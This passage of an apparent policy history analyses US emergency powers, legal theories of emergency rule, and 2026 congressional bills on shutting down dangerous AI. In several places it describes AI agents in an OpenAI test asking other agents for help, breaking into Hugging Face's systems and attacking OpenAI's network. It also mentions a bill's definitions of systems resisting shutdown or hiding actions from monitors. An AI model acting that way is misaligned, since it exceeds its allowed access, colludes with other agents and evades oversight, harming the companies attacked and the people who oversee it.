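Congress would be no faster under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs how presidents declare emergencies and how they end. The text on GovInfo requires each chamber to meet within six months of a declaration, and every six months after that, to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that both chambers have in practice treated this as an opportunity to vote if a member introduces a resolution. The hypothetical halt would end four months before the first deadline. To end an emergency early over the president's veto, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers. Roberts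 noted that the first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in force more than four decades later.

### Lending power for a limited time

The Roman Republic kept the person who declared an emergency from taking charge of it. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who ran the government, to appoint a dictator. The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman describes the safeguards in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A consul could not appoint himself, which gave him a reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator's term lasted at most six months and could not be renewed. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Romans appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none broke the six-month rule.

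The Roman model would allow the halt if Congress asked for it and the president put someone else in charge, perhaps a retired judge. Sixty days would be well within the limit. Ackerman admires the design but thinks it unsuitable for modern democracies, which choose experienced politicians as leaders and would be foolish to replace them "just when the going got roughest". The rules also worked only while ambitious Romans respected them. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title of dictator without accepting the time limit.

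The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter tried to turn such experience into general rules. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he argued that democracies sometimes need to concentrate power temporarily to survive, and he set eleven conditions for doing it safely. Among other things, concentrating power must be indispensable to preserving the state and its constitutional order. Those who will hold the emergency power must not decide whether it is needed or when it ends. The government must arrange for its end at the outset, and officials must answer afterwards for what they did.

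The halt meets Rossiter's condition of a fixed end date but fails others. The same president would declare the emergency and exercise the power, and an attack on one company did not endanger the American state. Rossiter would therefore reject the halt, though his answer could change if AI agents disabled the electricity grid and Congress made the decision. But nobody enforces his eleven conditions, and ignoring them would not in itself break any law.

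Ackerman would turn some of these principles into binding rules. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he did not consider a threat to the existence of the United States. He feared a cycle in which each attack leads to repressive laws that outlast the panic. He thought emergency powers should reassure the public, help prevent a second strike, and then expire. He therefore proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each extension needs more votes than the last.

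The president could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, or for two if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the next two 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. The table applies these rules to the halt of 21 July, assuming that Congress was sitting, that every member voted in both chambers, and that the first extension lasted two months.

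| Congress must vote by | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes | Halt may continue until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | Simple majority | 218 | 51 | 28 September 2026 |
| 28 September 2026 | 60 per cent | 261 | 60 | 28 November 2026 |
| 28 November 2026 | 70 per cent | 305 | 70 | 28 January 2027 |
| 28 January 2027 | 80 per cent | 348 | 80 | 28 March 2027 |

Ackerman's rules would permit a sixty-day halt if a simple majority approved it within a week. The rules would matter more if the president kept extending the halt. By late January 2027, 21 senators could end the emergency under his escalator, whereas under present law 34 could keep it in force by upholding the president's veto.

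Ackerman would also make it harder for the executive to hide its mistakes. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and those committees would get complete and immediate access to government documents. An opposition-led inquiry would publish a report within a year of the emergency's end.

South Africa's constitution already has a simpler escalator, requiring a simple majority at first and 60 per cent for later renewals. Ackerman concedes that the United States is unlikely to amend its constitution this way, but he thinks an ordinary statute could achieve much of the same effect. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* (2024) proposes a more modest change, under which an emergency would lapse unless Congress passed a resolution approving its renewal.

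The escalator suits AI less well than terrorism. After a bombing, the police learn more and the public calms down, so it is reasonable to require more votes to extend emergency powers as time passes. The danger from AI may instead grow as models improve, which would make a halt hardest to extend when the country needed it most. Ackerman could reply that Congress would have had months to pass a permanent law by simple majority (though a president could veto it). This is a good reply if Congress can legislate on AI in six months. A fixed limit of sixty days has a related flaw. Poland's constitution ends every emergency after a single extension, even if the danger continues, and Ackerman warns that officials are then tempted to break the law.

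### Acting outside the law

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, thought no set of rules could solve the problem. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). The exception was his term for a danger so extreme that normal law no longer applies. He argued that legislators cannot list such dangers in advance or say what it will take to meet them, so somebody has to decide. In his view, whoever can do so and be obeyed holds the highest power in the state.

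Schmitt would say that the law cannot settle whether the president may halt training. In his view, if she declares an exception and the companies stop, she has shown that she is sovereign. His theory gives citizens no way to tell a leader who is saving the constitution from one who is destroying it. Ackerman calls Schmitt a fascist thinker who used the idea of emergency as "a battering ram against liberal democracy".

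Schmitt's account does, however, describe part of what happened in July. Nobody had defined an AI emergency in advance, so somebody had to decide whether the attack was one. OpenAI decided to stop the tests, delay training and tell the public, whereas Schmitt assumed that this kind of decision belonged to the state.

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross accepts that officials will sometimes break the law in a crisis, but he wants them to admit it. Under his approach, the president could order the halt if she believed it necessary, say openly that no law allowed it, and leave the public to judge her. Congress might ratify the order afterwards and protect the officials who carried it out. If it refused, they could face lawsuits or prosecution. Lincoln did something similar at the start of the Civil War, when he suspended the right to challenge detention in court and then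 asked Congress for approval.

Gross's main reason is that openly breaking the law does less lasting damage to it than straining its meaning. Lutnick's reading of "export" illustrates the concern, because the next commerce secretary can use it too. A president who admitted she was acting without authority would leave her successors no legal theory to reuse.

Ackerman doubts that such lawbreaking could be contained, because officials who come to see it as a virtue may stir up more fear so they can continue. Gross's approach also depends on officials risking punishment. The Supreme Court reduced that risk in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts. Presidents can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes. The public would also need good evidence to judge the official. OpenAI published its detailed account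 on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. Voters would have had both after the halt began but before it ended.

### Deference or legality

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule worry more about judges blocking useful orders than about unlawful orders. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments must always trade some liberty for security, and that in an emergency the executive is best placed to choose the balance because it can act quickly, keep secrets and gather information. Judges, they argue, have incomplete information and little experience of the new threat, so when they overrule the executive they are at least as likely to make a mistake as to correct one.

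Posner and Vermeule would probably let the halt stand if the president had a plausible case that it made the country safer. But they argue in a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, that elections and public opinion now restrain presidents more than law does. A president who wants people to believe her can also limit her own power, for instance by giving members of the other party a role. She might let sceptical experts examine OpenAI's records and promise to end the halt if they found no continuing danger.

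Their argument is weakest on who has the information. OpenAI knew far more about the attack than the White House did, at least once its investigation had begun. A judge can order a company to produce documents and can question its engineers under oath. After a week of hearings, the court might understand the danger as well as the president did, and it would have heard from the companies that disagreed with her.

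The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus takes the opposite view. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that governments must act through law even in emergencies. For him, this means officials need both a statute to cite and reasons that an independent body can test. He uses the term legal "black hole" for a space where officials can do as they like, and "grey hole" for one where some legal procedures exist but are too weak to restrain anyone. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes are worse, because they make arbitrary power look lawful.

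He would allow the halt only under a statute that authorised it and gave the companies a real chance to contest the president's reasons. IEEPA might not be enough. In the tariff case, the government claimed that courts could not review a president's declaration of an emergency, and a halt resting on such a declaration would look very much like a grey hole. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) have similar sympathies. They wrote *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* against Ackerman's proposal and object to "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" in times of danger.

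This approach relies heavily on judges, who have often failed in emergencies. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, and Ackerman stresses that Justice Hugo Black, a great defender of civil liberties, wrote the opinion. Dyzenhaus answers that legislatures can design better bodies. He is interested in a British immigration tribunal where lawyers with security clearance can see secret evidence and argue on behalf of people who cannot see it. A similar tribunal with technical staff could review a halt in days. But Congress would have to create it first, and until then, under Dyzenhaus's theory, the president would have to let the companies continue training.

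### Where AI does not fit

These theories mostly assume that an emergency has a recognisable beginning. In Ackerman's theory, it is a successful terrorist attack. The July crisis could have begun on 12 May, when an agent left the first note asking other agents for help, or in late May, when OpenAI staff noticed something wrong. It could equally have begun on 11 or 16 July. The choice matters a great deal for a short measure, because a sixty-day halt that began on 12 May would have run out on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems.

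The end of the emergency is just as unclear. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but they went on attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. If other companies' models soon gain the same abilities, the danger did not end then either. Ackerman objected to calling the struggle against terrorism a war because wars between states end with a surrender or a treaty, while a war on terrorism could justify emergency powers indefinitely. A president could likewise cite the danger from AI to justify emergency powers for as long as companies kept improving it.

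Ackerman's solution is to wait for a disaster, but by then the harm from AI may be irreversible. The alternative is to act on a forecast. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that growing fears of catastrophic AI threaten to make emergency powers normal for state and federal officials before any emergency has occurred. The July attack doesn't fit neatly into either case, since it was a real event with limited damage and alarmed people mainly because of what it suggested about later models.

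Another problem is that companies control the evidence. Ackerman would give the opposition access to government files because he expects the executive to hide what it knows. On 16 July, a committee with every document in the White House might have learned little more than Hugging Face had just announced. For AI, lawmakers would need access to company records, and companies would need a legal duty to report incidents quickly. Even these measures might not have been enough in July. OpenAI had the evidence in May, but the people who saw it and the people responsible for security did not put it together.

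The most serious difference is what the executive stands to gain. When Truman seized the steel mills, he gained control of steel production. A president who could stop private companies from training AI models might end up deciding which of them could resume and on what terms, and might also exempt the military's own projects. When the emergency ended sixty days later, the government could have a lead in AI that it did not have before. It could not give up that lead as simply as a Roman dictator gave up his powers at the end of his term.

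Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, explains why that lead could be dangerous. He argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes them. A president now needs thousands of people to carry out a sweeping order, and some of them will object, leak it to the press or resign. If AI systems did that work, the president would need far fewer people to agree. Posner and Vermeule's reliance on public opinion would then look less safe, because a government with such systems could also watch and influence the public far more effectively.

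This is a reason to design the halt carefully, but it doesn't show that presidents should never have the power. Without that power, the same capabilities would stay with a few companies run by unelected managers. Today's models also cannot replace most of the civil service. A statute could reduce the temptation by applying any halt to the government's own training projects and barring agencies from taking over the models of companies they had stopped. It could also follow the Roman rule and give someone other than the president the decision to resume.

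## The AI Kill Switch Act and the pace of Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would give officials specific authority to shut down dangerous AI systems, so they would not have to stretch an export law or the emergency act of 1977 to do it. Four months later, the bill was still in committee.

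### What the bill would allow

Lieu's published draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers only large systems and large companies. Training the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

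The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules for these companies. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down, and would have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. An incident counts if a system resists a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability or action from a monitoring system, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The definition also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

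Once the homeland security secretary determines that an incident has happened, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, from slowing the model to shutting it down. The secretary must act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom can block the order. Fines can reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the technology. The department can impose a fine only after notice and a hearing.

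A company would have clearer remedies than Anthropic had in June. It would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused, so the company would have a result within a week. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. But asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

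Congress would get a report on each order, giving the incident, the company and the actions required, but again the bill sets no deadline for it. Neither the orders nor the power to issue them would expire. By contrast, The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* describes reforms that would limit presidential emergencies to 30 days unless Congress voted to extend them. The public would learn little, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information law and does not require the department to publish its reasons.

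### The Hugging Face attack under the bill's definitions

The bill might not have applied to the attack that made it famous. The published draft is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it could hardly have been written with that case in mind. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that Lieu and Moran's press release also cited the government's action against Fable 5 on 12 June.

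However, an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's tests and involved a model the company had not released. Government lawyers could argue that the agents left the test when they left OpenAI's systems, because under the bill red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still looking for answers to the test, and that the bill exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

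It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Its tests are a system's training cost and a company's revenue, so OpenAI might qualify through its existing products and then be responsible for everything it builds. But the revenue test refers to income from "such technology". If a court took that to mean the particular model, even a new release would be exempt until the year after it had earned $500 million. Fable 5, for instance, had earned nothing in 2025. CISA could update the definitions by rule, but a company facing a shutdown would challenge them in court.

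The bill's 15-day reporting deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public two days after its monitoring raised the alarm. A report on the warning signs of late May would have been far more useful, because the government would have had it by mid-June, a month before the attack. But the testing exemption might have excused OpenAI from filing that report too.

The bill also would not have authorised the two other measures discussed in this history. On 12 June, officials knew of a way around Fable 5's filters but of no covered incident, so the department could not have ordered a shutdown under the bill. Lutnick could still have used the export law, which the bill leaves untouched. An order under the bill also applies only to the company involved, so it could not halt training across the whole industry. If Congress passed the bill, a president who wanted such a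 halt would probably have a harder case under *Youngstown*, because Congress would have considered shutdowns and chosen something narrower.

### Writing emergency powers in advance

One supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Legislators who write the rules early do not know which company the first order will target or which party will hold the White House, so they have some reason to make the rules fair. Companies can also prepare early. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which is about emergency planning in China, suggests that developers announce beforehand how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would trigger a response, and what safeguards they would then apply. Developers would then already have a plan when a test result is bad.

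Frazier also wants legislators to settle these questions before a crisis, but mainly to restrain the officials who will use the powers. He is concerned about governors, some of whom used emergency authority very broadly during the COVID-19 pandemic. He wants the law to define an objective trigger for an emergency and to limit what a governor may do and how long the emergency lasts. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters capped a governor's disaster declaration at 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

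H.R. 9917 is uneven on these three points. A count of deaths or dollars is an objective trigger, but a loss-of-control scenario requires no harm, so a sales agent that kept offering discounts its operator had forbidden might qualify. The bill requires "proportionate" action and gives examples of its scope, but the list is not exhaustive and the department judges what is proportionate. The bill sets no limit on how long the action can last.

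The objection to such latitude is that a president could use it against companies he dislikes. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that the White House's handling of model evaluations shows how officials would use broad discretion, and warns that they could shut down a model because of its outputs. The institute wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge and wants a clear threshold for shutdowns. It cites a draft that Anthropic had offered lawmakers, which sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The worry has some historical support. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many American emergency powers have turned into "near-blank checks" for the executive.

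If a high threshold means officials must wait until people have died, it has the same drawback as the Atlantic Council's test of ongoing harm. Anthropic's wording covers a model that "materially contribut[es]" to such harm, but doesn't specify how long before the harm anyone may act. The vague clauses in H.R. 9917 are the ones that would let the department stop a system early. It would make more sense to keep them and limit the orders made under them. For example, an order issued before serious harm occurred could expire after 30 days unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it.

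Limits can also go too far. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) calls the restrictions that many state legislatures placed on governors after the pandemic a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection". An objective trigger also will not end arguments about whether an emergency exists. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, though he invoked no legal power. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* replied that such talk could make the public less willing to believe a real alarm.

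### The FRONTIER Act and the states

On the day Lieu introduced his bill, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more ambitious one. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that their bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors.

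The bill also contains an emergency power that fits the July attack better than Lieu's does. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power therefore covers models that have never been released to customers, and the secretary could act before any damage occurs. But acting early requires predicting a catastrophe, so critics of executive discretion have at least as much to fear from this bill as from Lieu's. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems in response to the attack and hoped for a committee vote on amendments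 in September.

The fight over the bill has been mostly about state laws. Its predecessor, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use such a clause to get state measures struck down in court. The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would spare state rules that protect minors.

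Those three areas are the main ones states have been trying to regulate. Lawyers call this kind of preemption a ceiling, because states may not demand more than the federal government does. Under a floor, they may demand more but not less. Companies prefer a ceiling because they can then build one compliance programme instead of fifty. Lieu accepts that federal law may displace weaker state rules but would reject a ceiling. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn her bill into a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that she might go ahead without him.

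A ceiling is riskiest when federal rules are slow to arrive. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If the FRONTIER Act's rules were delayed in the same way, states could lose the power to require reports years before companies had to report to the federal government. Congress could avoid that by delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect.

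### From July to January

H.R. 9917 attracted almost no support in the weeks after the attack, and PolicyRisk (2026) lists no new cosponsors between its introduction and 15 September. Support grew after an Anthropic researcher resigned in early September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. By 5 October the bill had eleven cosponsors, two of them Republicans.

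For a few days in September, an AI safety law looked possible. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* on 15 September that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. But the House was about to leave until after the November election. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the window for acting before the midterms was "essentially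 shut".

That day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent, the Senate's fastest procedure, to advance a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, rather than the government, would control. A single objection blocks such a request, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. By 29 September, the wider Senate talks had stalled too, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

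The table counts the days from 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | Members introduce H.R. 9917 and H.R. 9925 | 12 |
| 16 September | Paul blocks Kennedy's bill | 67 |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections | 115 |
| 1 December | Neither House bill has become law | 143 |
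| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress begins and unpassed bills lapse | 176 |
| 2 April 2027 | First rules due, if the president signed H.R. 9917 on 2 January | 265 |

The department could issue orders from the day of signing, because the bill ties only the companies' duties to the new rules. Even so, the government would have waited about half a year for a power comparable to the one Lutnick improvised in little more than a day.

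In November, Lieu said that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, said that House Republicans hoped to use their remaining weeks in the majority to pass the AI bill that Obernolte had co-written in the summer. Limits on exporting AI chips had better prospects, because members could attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. No bill with similar prospects included a shutdown power.

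### What held Congress up

Several lawmakers said they needed more time to think. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This was a fair question, since a careless definition could cover a lot of ordinary software. He also proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Speaker Mike Johnson also said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later he said that companies "can self-regulate", which suggests that more time would not have changed his mind.

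Deliberation did lead to some proposed changes. Trahan's outline addressed the complaint about state laws, and Politico reported that her new version would also require developers to disclose how they use AI to build better AI. But H.R. 9917 still had its testing exemption in late November, so the delay had not fixed the bill's most obvious fault.

President Trump's opposition probably mattered more. He called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican leaders, who decided what reached the floor, doubted that any bill would get a vote before the election. Trump had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, so his position was not fixed. But leaders rarely use scarce floor time on a bill they expect the president to veto.

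Party conflict only partly explains the pace of Congress. Both House bills had sponsors from each party, and Roll Call found that neither party had united behind a plan. Preemption divided both parties internally. In February the White House had called an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, "unfixable". The bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate.

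Lobbying is the hardest cause to establish. Companies had an interest in a federal ceiling, and Anthropic circulated its own draft. The industry's best-known leaders publicly asked for restraint in September, but that does not show what their lobbyists asked for in private. The election calendar caused more visible delay. The House went home one week into the most intense public alarm about AI that Congress had yet faced. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering state agencies to propose a kill-switch requirement by 16 November (San Jose Inside, *Newsom Changes Mind on AI, Orders CA Agencies to Develop Safety Plans*), although his order produced proposals rather than a binding rule.

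The new Congress will remove some of these obstacles. Lieu joins the House leadership in January, and Democrats will control the floor in both chambers. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions, and any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Given the majorities Lau and colleagues report, an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

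## Two presidents' executive orders on AI, 2023 and 2025

Congress had been slow to legislate on AI for years before H.R. 9917, and two presidents with opposite aims had already issued executive orders without a statute written for their purposes. On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted state laws that he thought burdened AI companies too heavily.

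### What Biden's order did in fifteen months

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to bind private companies. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let presidents steer industry toward military needs, and it allows the government to demand information from companies. Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report its training plans, its measures to protect the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing power at the time.

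The Commerce Department demanded some reports directly, but a regular reporting system took longer. In September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and asked for public comments. The bureau, which later handled the Fable 5 controls, had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Most of Biden's instructions went to federal agencies, which could start work sooner. By July 2024, the new AI Safety Institute had written guidelines on how developers can prevent misuse of their models, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had published final frameworks on managing the risks of generative AI and developing it securely. The White House also reported that federal agencies had hired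 more than 200 people for AI work.

Revoking the order ended the reporting duty but did not automatically undo what agencies had already done, so three days later Trump used another order to tell them to review all those actions and suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his own policy.

In 2025, Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Anthropic, CAISI assessed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Trump's officials were therefore using expertise that the government had begun to build under an order he had cancelled.

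The rules for the government's own use of AI also survived in part. Biden's budget office had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and take precautions with risky systems. Trump's budget office replaced that guidance in April 2025 but kept the officers and a shorter set of precautions. Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring the office to issue such guidance, so Trump could change its content but not simply abandon it.

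### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders last longer than Biden's did. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017) studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found support for a theory that an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed features and later changes in the political climate. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the same subject, presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 in some way and revoked 31 per cent of them.

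New presidents revoke some of their predecessors' executive orders but leave many more in place. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Non-ceremonial orders issued between 1937 and 2020 had about an 11 per cent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and a successor from the other party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points.

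These averages include many routine orders. Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, and his White House described them all as obsolete or inactive. A prominent and disputed order like Biden's was surely more likely than average to be revoked.

What an order does also affects how long it lasts. Presidents have revoked about 21 per cent of the orders that directly released, moved or assigned government property or staff, compared with about 30 per cent of other orders. It is harder to take back land the government has sold than to cancel an instruction that officials must keep enforcing, such as Biden's reporting duty. By contrast, companies already had NIST's frameworks, and a later order could not undo what engineers had learned from them.

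### Haste or a change of party

One explanation for the revocation is that Biden acted too fast. On this account, an order signed without hearings or a vote contains more mistakes and has fewer defenders, so a successor can cancel it easily. No study has properly tested this. On the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, Thrower listed the link between how officials draft an order and how long it lasts among the questions ripe for research.

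This case doesn't support the explanation well. Biden's officials negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies in July and September 2023, before he signed the order, so it was not especially hasty. That December, when agencies had barely started carrying it out, Trump promised to cancel it. The 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Some Republicans also objected to how Biden made the policy, complaining that he had stretched the Defense Production Act, but a better legal basis would not have answered the platform's objections.

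The rival explanation is that a Republican president would have revoked any Biden order. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on the same day, on subjects from climate to public health, and he is unlikely to have judged each by how carefully it was prepared. Political conditions also favoured him. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile or united Congress and strong public disapproval, and in January 2025 Trump's party controlled both chambers.

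Taken literally, though, this explanation is also wrong. In December 2020, a month after losing the election, Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, and Biden left it in force. Biden signed a cybersecurity order four days before leaving office, and Trump amended it in June 2025 but did not revoke it. Both orders survived a change of party because the new president accepted most of their content. Biden's AI order was revoked because control of the White House changed and the new president objected to its content.

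Biden's use of an order instead of a statute mattered more than how quickly the order was drafted. Another year of consultation would probably not have kept Trump from revoking it, but repealing a law would usually have taken sixty votes in the Senate. Biden had little prospect of getting such a law because Republicans held the House in October 2023, so his realistic alternative was to have no reporting duty at all.

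An order can also outlast the president who signed it by strengthening groups that want to keep it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to describe how a sympathetic president can strengthen a weak interest group, which then softens opposition to the policy. The reporting duty required paperwork from companies and gave them no reason to defend it. The testing institute, with which OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, could offer developers government expertise on weapons and hacking that they cannot easily get elsewhere. This may help explain why the institute outlived the reporting duty, though Trump's officials also wanted it for their own purposes.

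### Trump's order against state AI laws

Trump issued his order after failing to get a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws through Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and an attempt to put it into a defence bill did even worse (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). If Trump had then declared the state laws void, he would have been close to Truman's position in *Youngstown*, claiming a power that Congress had just declined to grant.

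President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directs federal officials to sue states, withhold money from them and reinterpret existing law. Trump presented these as measures to use until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome national standard". He told his advisers to draft one that would not displace state laws on child safety or on how states themselves buy and use AI.

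| Step | Deadline under the order | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January |
| Notice tying broadband money to state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Officials missed the deadline and were still working on spending guidance in September |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 | The commission proposed one on 1 July, and it was still a proposal in late November |
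| Recommendation to Congress for a statute | None | The White House published a framework on 20 March; Congress had not passed a statute by late November |

Bondi met her deadline because she needed only an internal memo. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the memo lists the arguments the task force may use, mainly that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with federal rules. But a lawsuit doesn't suspend a law, and companies must obey it until a judge blocks it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes.

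In April 2026 the Justice Department took up its first case, joining a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Colorado replaced the law in May, and the case ended without a ruling.

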